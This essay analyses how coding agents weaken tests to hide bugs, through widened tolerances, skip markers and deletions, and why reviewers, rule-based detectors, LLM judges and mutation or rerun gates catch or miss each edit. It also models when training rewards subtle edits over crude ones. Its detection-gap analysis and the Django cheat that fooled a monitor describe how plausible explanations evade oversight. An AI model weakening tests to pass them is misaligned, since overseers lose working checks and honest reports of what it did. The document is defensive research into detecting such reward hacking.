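Reviewers can spot and reject a weakened test in an agent's pull request, but they comment less on tests than on the code that the tests check. Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018), in *When Testing Meets Code Review*, analysed more than 300,000 code reviews from three open-source projects (Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt). When a change included both production code and tests, 43% of the production files received at least one comment, compared with 29% of the test files. When a change contained only tests, 48% of the test files received at least one comment. Reviewers therefore seem to pay less attention to tests mainly when they also have production code to review. An agent that weakens a test to hide a bug in its new code usually submits both in the same pull request, so reviewers are less likely to comment on the test.

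The researchers found no sign that test files have fewer defects than other files, which would have been a reason to discuss them less. In their statistical model for predicting which files would turn out to be defective, whether a file was a test was the least informative of nine factors. Their measure of defects is rough because it relies on commit messages that mention a bug fix. Developers often add a test in the same commit that fixes a bug, so a sound test file may be counted as defective.

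Five of the 12 interviewees said reviewers sometimes don't look at the test files at all, because they think it is enough to see that the files exist. One admitted that "maybe we trust too much sometimes". Another said a manager will call about a bug in production but not about a bug in a test. In the same study, only about 3% of 600 comments on test files concerned wrong assertions. Some of those were about readability, such as a request to use a more specific assertion helper.

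### Test reviews on GitHub

The three projects used Gerrit, a platform where review is mandatory. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 68,892 pull requests from six GitHub projects, where review is often optional. The table shows the share of changed files that received a comment. Both studies left out changes without comments, so the shares among all changes are lower.

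| Files | Spadini and colleagues, Gerrit | Sun and colleagues, GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Production files, changed along with tests | 43% | 36% |
| Test files, changed along with production code | 29% | 27% |
| Production files in changes without tests | 44% | 39% |
| Test files in changes without production code | 48% | 38% |

Reviewers on GitHub divided their attention more evenly between tests and production code because they commented less on both and the drop was larger for production code.

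The projects also differed widely in how reviewers' comments were split between test and production files. When a test file and a production file changed together in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, the test file was slightly more likely to receive a comment. In the code editor VSCode, the odds of a comment were almost three times as high for the production file. Only 236 of the 24,796 reviewer comments in VSCode's history were on test files.

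Sun and colleagues then looked at what happened when each project adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, introduced in 2019. Across all six projects, the balance of comments did not change significantly. When they excluded VSCode as an outlier, the odds ratio shifted towards production code by a factor of about 1.4 immediately after adoption, with no further trend. They had good reasons for the exclusion, but the result is fragile because it depends on leaving out one of the six projects.

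After projects adopted GitHub Actions, the median number of comments per changed test file was zero, but in Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow it had been at or near zero before. The median was also zero in the Gerrit data, for both production and test files. The data library pandas and the data-processing system Spark provide better evidence of a decline, because their reviewers had discussed tests more before adoption and commented on them significantly less afterward. Even in these two projects, the adoption date may not mark the start of automated testing, since thousands of projects moved to GitHub Actions from an older service, Travis CI.

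Adopting GitHub Actions made no difference to where reviewers commented first. In pull requests that changed both production and test files, the first comment was on a test 25% of the time before adoption and 26% afterwards. The amount of changed production code mattered more, and reviewers were less likely to comment first on a test when the change was larger. A one-line edit to a test's tolerance is therefore especially easy to overlook if it comes with several hundred lines of new code.

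### Information missing from the diff

Suppose that a reviewer does read the edited line, and that the agent has added a comment to explain it:

```diff
-    assert sample_variance(data) == pytest.approx(4.0, rel=1e-6)
+    # allow for floating-point differences between platforms
+    assert sample_variance(data) == pytest.approx(4.0, rel=0.1)
```

To judge this edit, the reviewer has to know where the 4.0 came from, and the number alone doesn't show that. If someone worked it out by hand from the formula, a new result of 3.8 is almost certainly wrong. If someone ran the function once and copied its output, the 4.0 may have been wrong and 3.8 could be the correction.

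The reviewer also has to know how much correct results normally vary. Here they hardly vary, but the edited line shows only the function's name. A reader who doesn't know the statistical term might think `sample_variance` draws a random sample.

Finally, the reviewer has to know which bugs the test should catch. With the new tolerance, the test passes even when the code uses the wrong divisor, but nothing in the test mentions the divisor. The reviewer could find the change that introduced the line, but the original author may not have written down a reason.

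Half of the developers Spadini and colleagues interviewed complained about this lack of context. Their review tools showed only the changed files and lines, and made it hard to see a test beside the code it checks. To see the missing context, two of the developers downloaded the change and opened it in their own programming environment. A reviewer who did the same here could restore the old tolerance, run the test and get 3.8 instead of the expected 4.0. This would take a few minutes, but only a reviewer who already doubted the comment would do it.

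A reviewer needs none of this knowledge to see the block of red where a test file was deleted and ask why the tests are gone. The answer is often easy to check, because if the feature still exists, its tests probably should too.

Small edits may not be so easy to miss. One interviewee said that a changed line, such as a comparison flipped from "greater than" to "less than", made them ask why, whereas newly added code took more effort to understand. Reviewers may therefore question an edited assertion more readily than a new test that was weak from the start. In the tolerance example, though, the comment above the line already gives a reason for the change.

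### Plausible reasons and green builds

An agent's explanation for widening a tolerance is believable because honest programmers often widen tolerances for the same reason. Suppose that 19 of every 20 widened tolerances in a project are justified, and that checking one properly takes half an hour. A reviewer would then spend ten hours for each bad edit found. Under those conditions it is reasonable to accept a sensible-sounding explanation, and AI monitors can fall into the same habit, but it works less well with an agent that can produce a fluent explanation for any edit.

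CI failures normally help reviewers decide where to look. A failed variance test, for example, would lead them almost directly to the faulty divisor. Once the agent widens the tolerance, the build passes and reviewers no longer have that reason to look.

Reviewers also treat tests as evidence that the code is correct. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them that they have checked a pull request enough to approve it. For work by people, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41%). For work by AI, only 24% chose tests, and 55% said they had to be able to reason through the critical cases themselves.

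*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey how willing reviewers are to accept a change without further explanation if it passes CI. For added tests, 80% were likely to accept a person's change and 62% an AI's. Reviewers are more careful with AI work, but most would still accept its tests on these terms. The effect of AI authorship may be smaller than this gap suggests, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about an explanation from a human. One respondent had "stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions" because AI-written tests so often checked nothing useful.

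People may also be less careful in practice than they say they are. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no clear effect on their decisions. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

In many cases no person leaves a review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests by agents and found a recorded review for 39% of them. Many of those reviews came only from other AI tools, and people took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests. In repositories that had pull requests by both agents and humans, people reviewed the two at similar rates (30% and 31%), but about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions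 to an AI tool, compared with 2% on those by humans. Some reviewers may also have read a change and approved it without leaving a comment.

Weak tests don't seem to provoke much discussion either. Banik and colleagues found that small pull requests with several kinds of strong check got 1.7 times as many reviews and comments as small ones with only weak checks. Among large pull requests, the ratio was 2.5. If reviewers regularly objected to weak checks, the difference would probably be smaller or reversed. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the pull requests with strong checks also came from more popular repositories, where more people can comment.

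### Experiments with planted bugs

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers weakened assertions in existing tests and counted how many of those changes reviewers caught. The studies above measure comments, approvals and opinions, and a file may have no comments because it needed none. There are good reasons to believe that human reviewers miss subtle edits, but the claim has not been tested directly.

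The closest experiment is by Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*. They planted bugs in the production code and tests of two changes to JPacman, a small Java game, and asked 92 developers to find them. Developers who saw the production code first found 17% of the bugs in the tests, while those who saw the tests first found 40% in about the same time. The tests-first group found about as many production bugs as the other group, but only 8% of the planted maintainability problems in the production code, such as misleading names, compared with 21%.

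Most reviewers work in the less favourable order. In an accompanying survey of 103 developers, only 18 always or almost always started with the tests. Some said they follow the order in which the review tool lists the files, and GitHub's alphabetical list usually puts the `src` folder before `tests`. Sun and colleagues also cite evidence that a file's position influences whether reviewers find its defects. It comes from *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment that planted defects in the first and last files of a five-file change.

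Even the developers who saw the tests first missed more than half of the bugs in them, although the researchers had told everyone to look for bugs. But the planted bugs were ordinary mistakes in newly added tests, such as a wrong boundary or a badly copied line. A weakened assertion might be easier to catch because the diff shows the stricter version directly above it, or harder because the new line is valid code and comes with an explanation.

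People can be good at detecting reward hacking when they know what to look for and have the full record of the session. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), three software engineers read synthetic transcripts of coding sessions and looked for reward hacking, including changes to tests. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the difficulty of detecting it at 2.5 on average. A transcript can show that a test failed just before the agent widened the test's tolerance, but a pull request reviewer usually sees only the final diff.

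## What automated checks catch and miss

Automated checks can point reviewers to weakened tests, but each check measures something different. Suppose a team asks an agent to speed up a correct `sample_variance` function. The agent's new version mistakenly divides by *n* and returns 3.8, so the test fails, and the agent edits the test to make it pass. The table shows which checks would flag each edit it might make, assuming pytest runs with its default settings and no other test calls the function.

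| Check | Tolerance widened to `rel=0.1` | Reduced to `is not None` | Expected value changed to 3.8 | Exception ignored | Non-strict xfail marker | Skip marker | Test deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate or exit code | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Number of tests found | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Line coverage | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Any edit to a test file | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
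| Rules on the diff | partly | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Language model as judge | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps |
| Mutants caught before and after | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Original tests, rerun | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Checks with a full row of "yes" can also flag legitimate edits. If the team had asked for the population variance, dividing by *n* would be right, and the agent should change the expected value to 3.8. The test diff would be identical, so all three of these checks would flag it. Only a person or model that knew the request could tell the two cases apart.

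### Exit codes, test counts and coverage

When an agent weakens or deletes a test to make the suite pass, the exit code can't reveal the edit. Comparing the number of tests with the previous run can reveal a deletion, but not if the agent adds a new test for each one it deletes.

A CI script can close part of this gap by storing each test's name and outcome, then listing every test that disappeared or went from passed to skipped or xfailed, no matter how many new tests the agent added. Renamed tests would cause some false alarms. The other four edits in the table leave a passing test with the same name, so this comparison can't find them.

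Coverage drops in the example only because a single test runs the function. Some researchers use stricter measures that count a line as covered only if it influences a value that an assertion checks. Canedo points out that a test comparing a function's output with itself still gets a perfect score on these measures, because the function influences both sides of the comparison.

### Flagging every edit to a test file

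Checking the list of changed files detects any test edit that remains in the final version, but agents often edit tests for good reasons. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 successful patches that 18 models wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 81.5% edited a test file and would have been flagged by this check.

Many of those edits were useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 mutants in the repaired code of 271 tasks. The tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6% and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. A project that discouraged agents from changing test files would lose this protection.

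A more practical check would ignore added tests and flag only changed or removed lines in existing ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* found that agents modify and delete existing tests less often than people do, so this check would probably flag a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's.

In *EVILGENIE*, the check for edited test files flagged six of Gemini CLI's runs, and none of them hid a wrong answer. In five, the agent deleted the tests after its solution had passed them. In the sixth, the agent rewrote the test script because it thought the script handled input and output badly, and the rewrite also removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues counted this run as reward hacking, although the submitted solution also passed the original script.

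Comparing the files at the end can also miss edits that an agent undoes. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) recorded every command that agents ran on altered LiveCodeBench tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. In three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced the impossible assertion with a statement that does nothing, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next step. Such an edit doesn't harm the merged tests, but the code would wrongly appear to have passed in a log of that test run.

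### Rules that search the diff

A rule for skip and xfail markers needs little more than a regular expression. This one matches an added line that contains one of the usual markers:

```
^\+\s*@(pytest\.mark\.(skip|xfail)|unittest\.(skip|expectedFailure))
```

A full rule would also cover markers that apply to a whole file and calls such as `pytest.skip()` inside a test, but there are only a few such forms. The rule can flag a skip without analyzing what the test was written to check, because a skipped test checks nothing.

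A tool can't detect a loosened assertion by searching for a fixed pattern. It has to pair the old assertion with the new one and compare what each accepts. In the variance test, both versions contain the number 4.0, so the tool can calculate that the accepted range grew from 3.999996 to 4.000004 before the change to 3.6 to 4.4 after it. If the expected value is a variable, the range is unknown until the test runs. Whether a changed number loosens the assertion also depends on the comparison it appears in. For arbitrary code, no program can always decide whether one test accepts more than another.

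Even a perfect comparison would not show whether the extra results are wrong, because the tool usually doesn't have the specification.

Rules can still find some suspicious assertions, such as an old assertion wrapped in a new `try` block or an expected value that comes from the code under test. Canedo argues that a tool could find many such values by tracing imports and calls, without running anything, but found no rule that does this in five sets of test-checking tools, including SonarQube's. Canedo still had to read each test to learn whether depending on the code under test made it worse at detecting bugs.

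The *FrogNano* detector combines rules with a language model. Its rules search the agent's commands, its diff and its claims of success, and they are deliberately broad. A model then reads each flagged run and decides whether it was a hack. Three of the detector's categories concern weakened tests:

- weakening a test file that the grader will overwrite, which shows intent but cannot affect the score
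- weakening an existing test file that the grader leaves alone, which can hide a regression and so raise the score
- adding a skip or xfail marker to an existing test

The categories don't cover scripts that an agent writes to reproduce a bug, even if their names begin with `test_`. These scripts are full of broad exception handlers and crude assertions, and they never become part of the patch.

Kim and colleagues ran the detector on 2,499 attempts by the final version of their agent. The rules flagged 546 attempts, and the appendix lists 31 of these (5.7%) as confirmed hacks. The main text gives a higher figure, 2.5% of all attempts, which would be about 62. By either count, the great majority of flags were false alarms. Agents often triggered the rules by adding a regression test or by looking through the project's history while debugging. In the tasks from Sphinx, a documentation tool,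 about 200 of 220 patches contained identical changes to configuration files, which came from the benchmark's environment, not the agent.

The most common type of confirmed hack was weakening a test that the grader would overwrite. To separate these cases from honest updates, the judging model checks whether the official fix, which serves as the specification, makes the new assertion true. If it does, the agent has adapted the test to the intended behaviour. A team reviewing an agent's new pull request has no official fix, so it can't use the detector's most important check.

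Some cases remain uncertain even with the official fix. An agent may honestly write a different fix and change an expected value to match it, without making the test less strict. Kim and colleagues consider about five of their judgements borderline because the edit may be a mistaken repair rather than a hack.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read a test, the code and the request together, so in principle it can judge changes that a fixed rule can't. Zhong and colleagues tested this on transcripts from *ImpossibleBench*, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors with the same prompt. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of 193 cheats on the single-file LiveCodeBench tasks. Of 2,371 cheats on the multi-file SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. These cheats include hard-coded answers and objects that compare equal to everything, so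 the rates don't show how often a monitor would catch a weakened test.

In one cheat that Opus 4 missed as the monitor, the task was to make Django's MySQL code use the setting `database` instead of the outdated `db`. The altered test required the outdated setting to take precedence when a user supplied both. The agent, also a Claude model, wrote code that passed this test and described the behavior as backward compatibility. Opus 4 accepted the explanation because the code supported both names. In this case the agent changed the code to fit a bad test, but a comment about platform differences could justify a wider tolerance in a test just as convincingly.

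Gabor and colleagues were much more positive about judges. They collected 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, of which 12 were reward hacks. As a judge, GPT-5 found 10 of the 12 and raised three false alarms. Both misses involved a faulty test case, which the judge couldn't see, so the wrong code looked like an honest mistake. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 found every hack and raised one false alarm.

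The two results conflict less than they seem to. *EVILGENIE* uses contest problems with short, single-file solutions, where a hard-coded answer is easy to spot, and Zhong and colleagues' monitors also did well on tasks of this kind. In a large project, special cases and compatibility code are normal, so a cheat is harder to tell from legitimate code. Gabor and colleagues also manually reviewed only the submissions that at least one method had flagged, plus a small sample of others, so a cheat that every method missed would probably be counted as legitimate.

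The researchers' judge read only the problem statement and the solution file, so it could not have detected a weakened test. They relied on a separate check for edited files to find those.

*EVILGENIE* also tried held-out tests, hiding 30% of each problem's test cases from the agent, up to ten per problem. Fourteen submissions passed the visible cases but failed at least one held-out case. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were partial solutions that exploited patterns in the tests, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's partial solutions passed the held-out cases as well. The held-out tests added little because the judge had already found most of what they revealed.

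Ghosh's more recent comparison also favours judges on small tasks. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheats by Claude models and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, while fixed rules caught 27 cheats. Every cheat was a special case written into a single function, and none left an edited test behind. The agents admitted the special case whenever a final prompt asked them to report what they had done, and the judge caught all 55 from those reports alone. An agent that left the cheat out of its report would be harder to catch.

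On a larger set of coding examples, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that four judges caught 67% to 87% of reward hacks and flagged 4% to 11% of honest solutions. The researchers chose the prompts and thresholds on the same data, so these figures may overstate the judges' accuracy. The best judge, Kimi K2.5, caught 87.1% of hacks with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. If 10 of every 1,000 pull requests hid a bug behind a weakened test, a judge with these rates would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 47 honest pull requests. Only about one flag in six would be correct.

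A judge's success depends heavily on what it can read. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome, but no independent record of what had happened on the machine or how the score was produced. The model's accuracy was 36.4%, worse than guessing, and it flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Deshpande and colleagues read samples of judges' reasoning and found that when judges caught a hack, they usually quoted specific code, such as an exception handler that silently let a test pass. Judges missed hacks when the user in the transcript seemed content, or when the agent discussed its shortcut so openly that it looked harmless. Sometimes they noticed an empty implementation but attributed it to poor engineering.

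For a weakened assertion, the judge's input should include at least the request, both versions of the test, and the result of running the old version on the new code. A failure like "Expected 4.0, got 3.8" is much harder to explain away than a changed tolerance on its own. The *FrogNano* judge also has to quote a command or a line of the diff for every hack it reports, so a person can check the verdict quickly.

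### Comparing mutants before and after an edit

Mutation testing directly measures how much of its ability to detect faults a weakened test loses. A project can use it as a gate by running the old and new versions of a test on the same mutants, then rejecting the edit or asking for a reason if the new version catches fewer.

The mutants must come from code that passes the original test. In the example, that is the code from before the agent's change, because the original test fails on the new code before the tool adds any mutants. On the old code, the test with the wider tolerance no longer catches two of the four mutants. The test that expects 3.8 fails there even without a mutant, which is a reason to look at the edit. If the function is new, or the old code was already wrong, there may be no code that passes the original test.

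*Testuary* (2026), a tool that has agents improve existing tests, follows a similar order. It records the suite's baseline score, lets the agent edit the tests while the source file stays read-only, and measures the score again. Since the code can't change, any difference in the score must come from the tests.

A gate should compare individual mutants, not just the totals. Suppose a suite catches 60 of 120 mutants, and an agent loosens one test so that the suite misses 2 of those 60, then adds tests that catch 10 others. The total rises to 68, which hides the loss. Canedo avoids this by tracking each mutant separately, and counts one as recovered if the tests missed it before a repair and catch it afterwards. A gate would look for the opposite change, from caught to missed. If another test still catches the mutants that the loosened test now misses, the suite's coverage of them is unchanged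 and the project can accept the edit.

The mutation score also depends on where the mutants are planted. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) compares planting them only in code changed by a commit with planting them in every line a test runs. The second approach finds more gaps, but a test may run a lot of code it was never meant to check, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean its assertions are weak. This matters less when a gate compares two versions of one test, because the unrelated code lowers both scores.

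The main obstacle is time. If a suite takes two minutes, running it on 120 mutants takes four hours, and doing so for both versions takes eight. Usually only a few tests have changed, though, and only those need to run. If they take one second, both sets of runs take four minutes, plus the time to build each mutant. That is practical for each pull request that edits an existing assertion.

The gate also misses anything that the mutants don't change. Shi and colleagues found that PIT, a mutation tool for Java, produced mutants for only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error, with the settings they used. An agent could therefore loosen the expected exception type in many tests without lowering the score. The researchers' own tool, which removes these statements or changes the type of error they raise, could handle 98.2% of them.

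Their results also show where assertions tend to be weak before any edits. Tests written by language models caught 84.2% of the changes to returned values, but only 62.5% of the changes to exception types. They caught just 53 of the 163 mutants that filled a returned object with default values, because they often checked only that an object was returned. If the original test already misses such mutants, comparing it with the edited test may show no drop in the number caught, so replacing a weak check with an even weaker one can go unnoticed.

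None of these mutants alters the wording of an error message, so a gate built on them would not detect that an agent had shortened the pattern in `test_port_too_high` to `port`. A project could cover this by adding its own mutants, such as one that changes 65535 to 1023 in the message.

Tests that come with a bug fix can be checked with less work by using the bug itself. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes a judge that sometimes undoes the agent's fix and reruns the agent's tests, which should then fail. In one case the fix raised a search limit to 30,000, and both of the agent's tests failed after the judge removed the fix. The judge took this as proof that the tests were sound, but tests that catch one bug can still miss others. One of these tests checks that a constant called `FILTER_BOOK_LIMIT` exists, so it would presumably pass even if no code used the constant.

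### Rerunning the original tests

Restoring the original tests works against every edit in the table because the edited version never runs. The check doesn't depend on detecting a looser tolerance or interpreting the agent's explanation. The original variance test runs on the new code, gets 3.8 and fails.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a reliable way to grade SWE-bench attempts with the official tests. After the agent's process ends, the grading program restores each file that the official tests will change and removes any file of the agent's that has the same name as a new official test. It then adds the official tests and runs pytest to list them. The attempt fails if the agent's files still prevent the program from adding the tests, or if pytest's list is empty.

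The protection covers only the files that the grader restores. The *FrogNano* detector has a separate category for weakening other test files because the official tests replace only some of a project's files. The grader may run the agent's version of an existing test elsewhere, and if the agent has loosened that test, it can miss a regression. A grader can avoid this by restoring all existing test files and the configuration files that control which tests run.

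Restoring the tests also doesn't stop cheats that leave the tests alone. Kim and colleagues' appendix presents a Django attempt as a confirmed and effective hack. The rules had flagged it for fetching the official fix, and the submitted code passed and matches that fix except for a comment. This is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that no hack succeeded.

A harmful edit can also escape detection if there is no bug for it to hide yet. Suppose the agent's faster variance function is correct, but the agent widens the tolerance anyway, to be safe. The original test still passes, so rerunning it doesn't expose the weaker assertion. Once the project merges the weaker test, a later change can introduce the wrong divisor unnoticed. Comparing mutants would reveal the loss immediately. The original tests also can't catch bugs in code they never run, and Moran found that in Python projects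 they didn't run most of the code that agents changed.

The biggest problem with a gate that requires the original tests is that some tests have to change. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for updating tests, includes a change to a Java trading program that adds a date and time field to a class called `BotStatus`. The existing test creates a `BotStatus` without that field, so the developers had to update the test along with the code. The gate would reject this correct change.

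*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) distinguishes tests that fail after a change in the code's behaviour from stale tests, which still pass but don't properly check the new behaviour. If a stale test is restored, the build still passes even though the new behaviour isn't properly tested.

Benchmarks avoid this problem because the project's developers have already written the updated tests. On a new pull request, the agent's version may be the only update, so the project needs another way to judge it. *TestEvo-Bench* accepts an updated test if it compiles, passes on the new code and exercises the changed behaviour. A test that creates a `BotStatus` with a date and asserts only that the result is not null could meet all three conditions. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a tool that updates outdated tests, therefore also measures how many mutants the updated test catches. By default it aims to catch them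 all, and it allows up to four rounds of revision.

### Combining the checks

The original tests and the mutants cover different gaps. Original tests reveal an edit that hides a bug now, and mutants reveal an edit that could let one through later. A project could combine them with the cheaper checks like this:

- Run the original tests, with their original configuration, on the agent's code. If one fails, stop the merge until somebody has compared the failure with the request.
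- Compare the outcomes by name, and ask for a reason for every test that has disappeared or that the runner now skips or expects to fail.
- For each changed assertion, run both versions on the same mutants and list those that only the old version catches.
- For each new test that accompanies a bug fix, undo the fix and confirm that the test fails.

The agent should not be able to edit the original tests, the scripts that run these checks or the record of the results. A language model can sort the remaining cases if it is given the request and the old test's result.

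There seems to be no published trial of this combination on weakened tests, so its false alarm rate is unknown. It should interrupt people much less often than a check that flags every edited test file, because a patch that only adds sound tests passes all four steps. It would still miss a loosened pattern for an error message if the code's current message was right and no mutant altered it.

In the variance example, the first step blocks the merge and reports that the function returned 3.8 where the original test requires 4.0. The reviewer no longer has to notice a changed tolerance among several hundred lines, but still has to decide which number is right. If the request was only to make the function faster, 4.0 is right. If the request was to "fix the variance" and nobody wrote down which variance the team wanted, no check can determine the right number from the repository, so the reviewer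 has to ask.

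## Whether training favours subtle weakening

Developers can also run such checks during training and lower the reward whenever they catch an agent editing tests. If the checks catch deleted tests more reliably than widened tolerances, the agent may learn to widen tolerances. It doesn't have to reason about the checks to do so, because training reinforces any behaviour that earns more than the alternatives. The argument has five premises:

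1. The agent sometimes makes edits of each kind, so training has something to reinforce.
2. The grader scores the agent's version of the tests.
3. The grader penalises crude edits more often than subtle ones.
4. Subtle edits still make the failing test pass.
5. Solving the task honestly earns less on average.

### The expected reward of an edit

Let *p* be the chance that an edit makes the suite pass and *d* the chance that the grader detects it. An edit that works earns the reward *R* if it goes unnoticed and costs the penalty *P* if the grader detects it. An edit that doesn't work earns nothing. The expected reward is then

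*p*[(1 − *d*)*R* − *dP*]

The probabilities in the next table are invented for illustration. *R* and *P* are both 1, and the agent can solve 30% of such tasks honestly.

| Choice | *p* | *d* | Expected reward | Expected reward without detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the test | 1 | 0.95 | −0.90 | 1 |
| Add a skip marker | 1 | 0.7 | −0.40 | 1 |
| Widen the tolerance | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
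| Solve the task honestly | – | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For the wider tolerance, the sum is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36, slightly more than honest work earns. Without detection, crude edits such as deleting or skipping the test would earn the most, because a test with a wider tolerance still fails when the wrong result is too far off. If the grader caught every edit, honest work would earn the most. Subtle edits earn the most only if the grader catches the crude ones and misses most of the subtle ones.

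In this example, a small improvement in the grader is enough to change the result. If it detects 30% of widened tolerances instead of 20%, their expected reward falls to 0.24 and honest work wins. Doubling the penalty has the same effect. In general, an edit beats honest work worth *h* only if

*d* < (*R* − *h*/*p*) / (*R* + *P*)

This limit is 0.25 for the wider tolerance and 0.35 for deletion, so an edit that works less often has to be harder to detect to be worthwhile. The pressure towards subtle edits also depends on whether the grader restores the original tests before scoring. If it does, *p* is zero for every edit and none is worthwhile.

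In practice, *p* and *d* are linked. An agent that can run the tests may keep widening the tolerance until they pass, but a wider tolerance is easier to notice. In the variance example, a relative tolerance of 0.1 accepts 3.8 in place of 4.0. If the function returned the standard deviation, 2.0, the tolerance would have to be 0.5. If it did not subtract the mean, the tolerance would have to be more than 26 times the expected value, which few reviewers would accept. However, some small edits nearly always make the test pass. Reducing the assertion to `is not None`, for example, works for all these bugs.

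### Which edits training can reinforce

Training can reinforce only what an agent tries, and in ordinary work agents may rarely try edits that weaken or disable tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports on 504 coding steps by four agents, in tasks that asked for new tests. The agents edited test files in 445 of the steps, but they never added a skip marker, and their version of the project never passed while the original tests failed. With no cases in 504 steps, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Training gives an agent far more opportunities to make such an edit. The 325 runs in Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, averaged about 59,000 attempts each, so an edit that an agent makes once in a thousand attempts would appear about 59 times in an average run.

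The closest test of the selection argument comes from mathematics. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained a small model on maths problems, with another language model judging its answers. The study covered 14 kinds of non-answer that some judges wrongly accept and measured, before training, how often the model produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it.

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to spread was the one with the highest product of starting frequency and acceptance rate (how often the judge accepted it). Acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first exploit correctly in only 6 of those runs, and starting frequency alone in 2.

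If test edits behave the same way, training might reinforce a crude edit before a subtle one. Suppose an agent adds 50 skip markers and widens 10 tolerances in 10,000 attempts, and the grader rewards 40% of the skips and 48% of the wider tolerances. The agent would then receive 20 rewards for skipping and about 5 for widening, so skipping would probably spread first.

A subtler edit could still become dominant later. In six of the runs that Lyu and colleagues examined, a second exploit spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once most attempts at a problem use the same exploit, another exploit earns more than the average reward, and so spreads, only if the judge accepts it more often. The model also has to keep trying the other exploit for it to spread. In one run, the exploit with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the model's answers,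 and the first exploit stayed dominant.

These results apply to a model that already produces the exploits. The untreated model did so in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added examples to its fine-tuning data. In three control runs without those examples, the model never learned to exploit the judge. The judges withheld rewards but imposed no extra penalty.

How often a model hacks at the start of training is a poor guide to when hacking becomes dominant. Deng and colleagues trained models on programming problems with two loopholes, one of which let them overwrite the tests, and recorded when at least half of the attempts exploited a loophole. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that level. The order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate all changed the timing. Moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking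 worse, while a better order allowed training to run almost twice as long before hacking took over. These results are consistent with those of Lyu and colleagues, who kept the training settings the same and mainly predicted which exploit would come first.

### Graders that ignore the edited tests

Many graders don't use the agent's version of the tests. The agent in *FrogNano* kept trying to weaken tests that the grader would overwrite. Kim and colleagues compared successive versions of the agent on SWE-bench Verified. Over the last four of five training rounds, the share of solved tasks rose from 49.1% to 61.5%, while confirmed hacking attempts, mostly attempts to weaken these tests, stayed at about 2% to 3%.

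Selection by detection can't easily explain edits that never increased the reward. The agent may have had the habit before this training, since the researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, whose earlier training may have used other graders. Protected tests may also do little to remove the habit. An agent that fixes the bug and needlessly weakens a test still gets the full reward, so training can reinforce both the fix and the weakening.

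The Qwen team found signs that tampering with tests didn't help agents pass in its training environment, which the team had hardened against several known shortcuts. Of the 3.69% of attempts that involved test-oracle tampering, 47.29% passed, compared with 59.99% of attempts overall. Agents looked up a published solution in 4.32% of attempts, and those passed much more often, at 72.34%.

The lower pass rate doesn't prove that training discouraged tampering, because agents may tamper mostly on hard tasks, when they are stuck. Training compares attempts at the same task, so if honest attempts at those tasks passed only 20% of the time, a 47% pass rate would still give tampering an advantage. The Qwen team's figures combine all tasks, so they don't show whether this happened.

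The tampering category is also broader than weakening. In its example, an agent created a new test file in Django's test folder to reproduce a bug, although it had just acknowledged an instruction not to modify the tests. Adding this file didn't weaken any existing test. About 1.7% of all attempts both tampered with a test and passed, and in some of these the code was probably correct anyway.

### Penalties from imperfect monitors

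No study appears to give separate detection rates for deletions, skip markers and wider tolerances during training. Graders probably catch deletions more often, because deletions are easier to detect automatically. The available experiments show more generally what happens when a monitor recognises some hacks and misses others.

The Qwen team trained an agent with a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious steps. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and this drop suggests how much of the original score had come from shortcuts.

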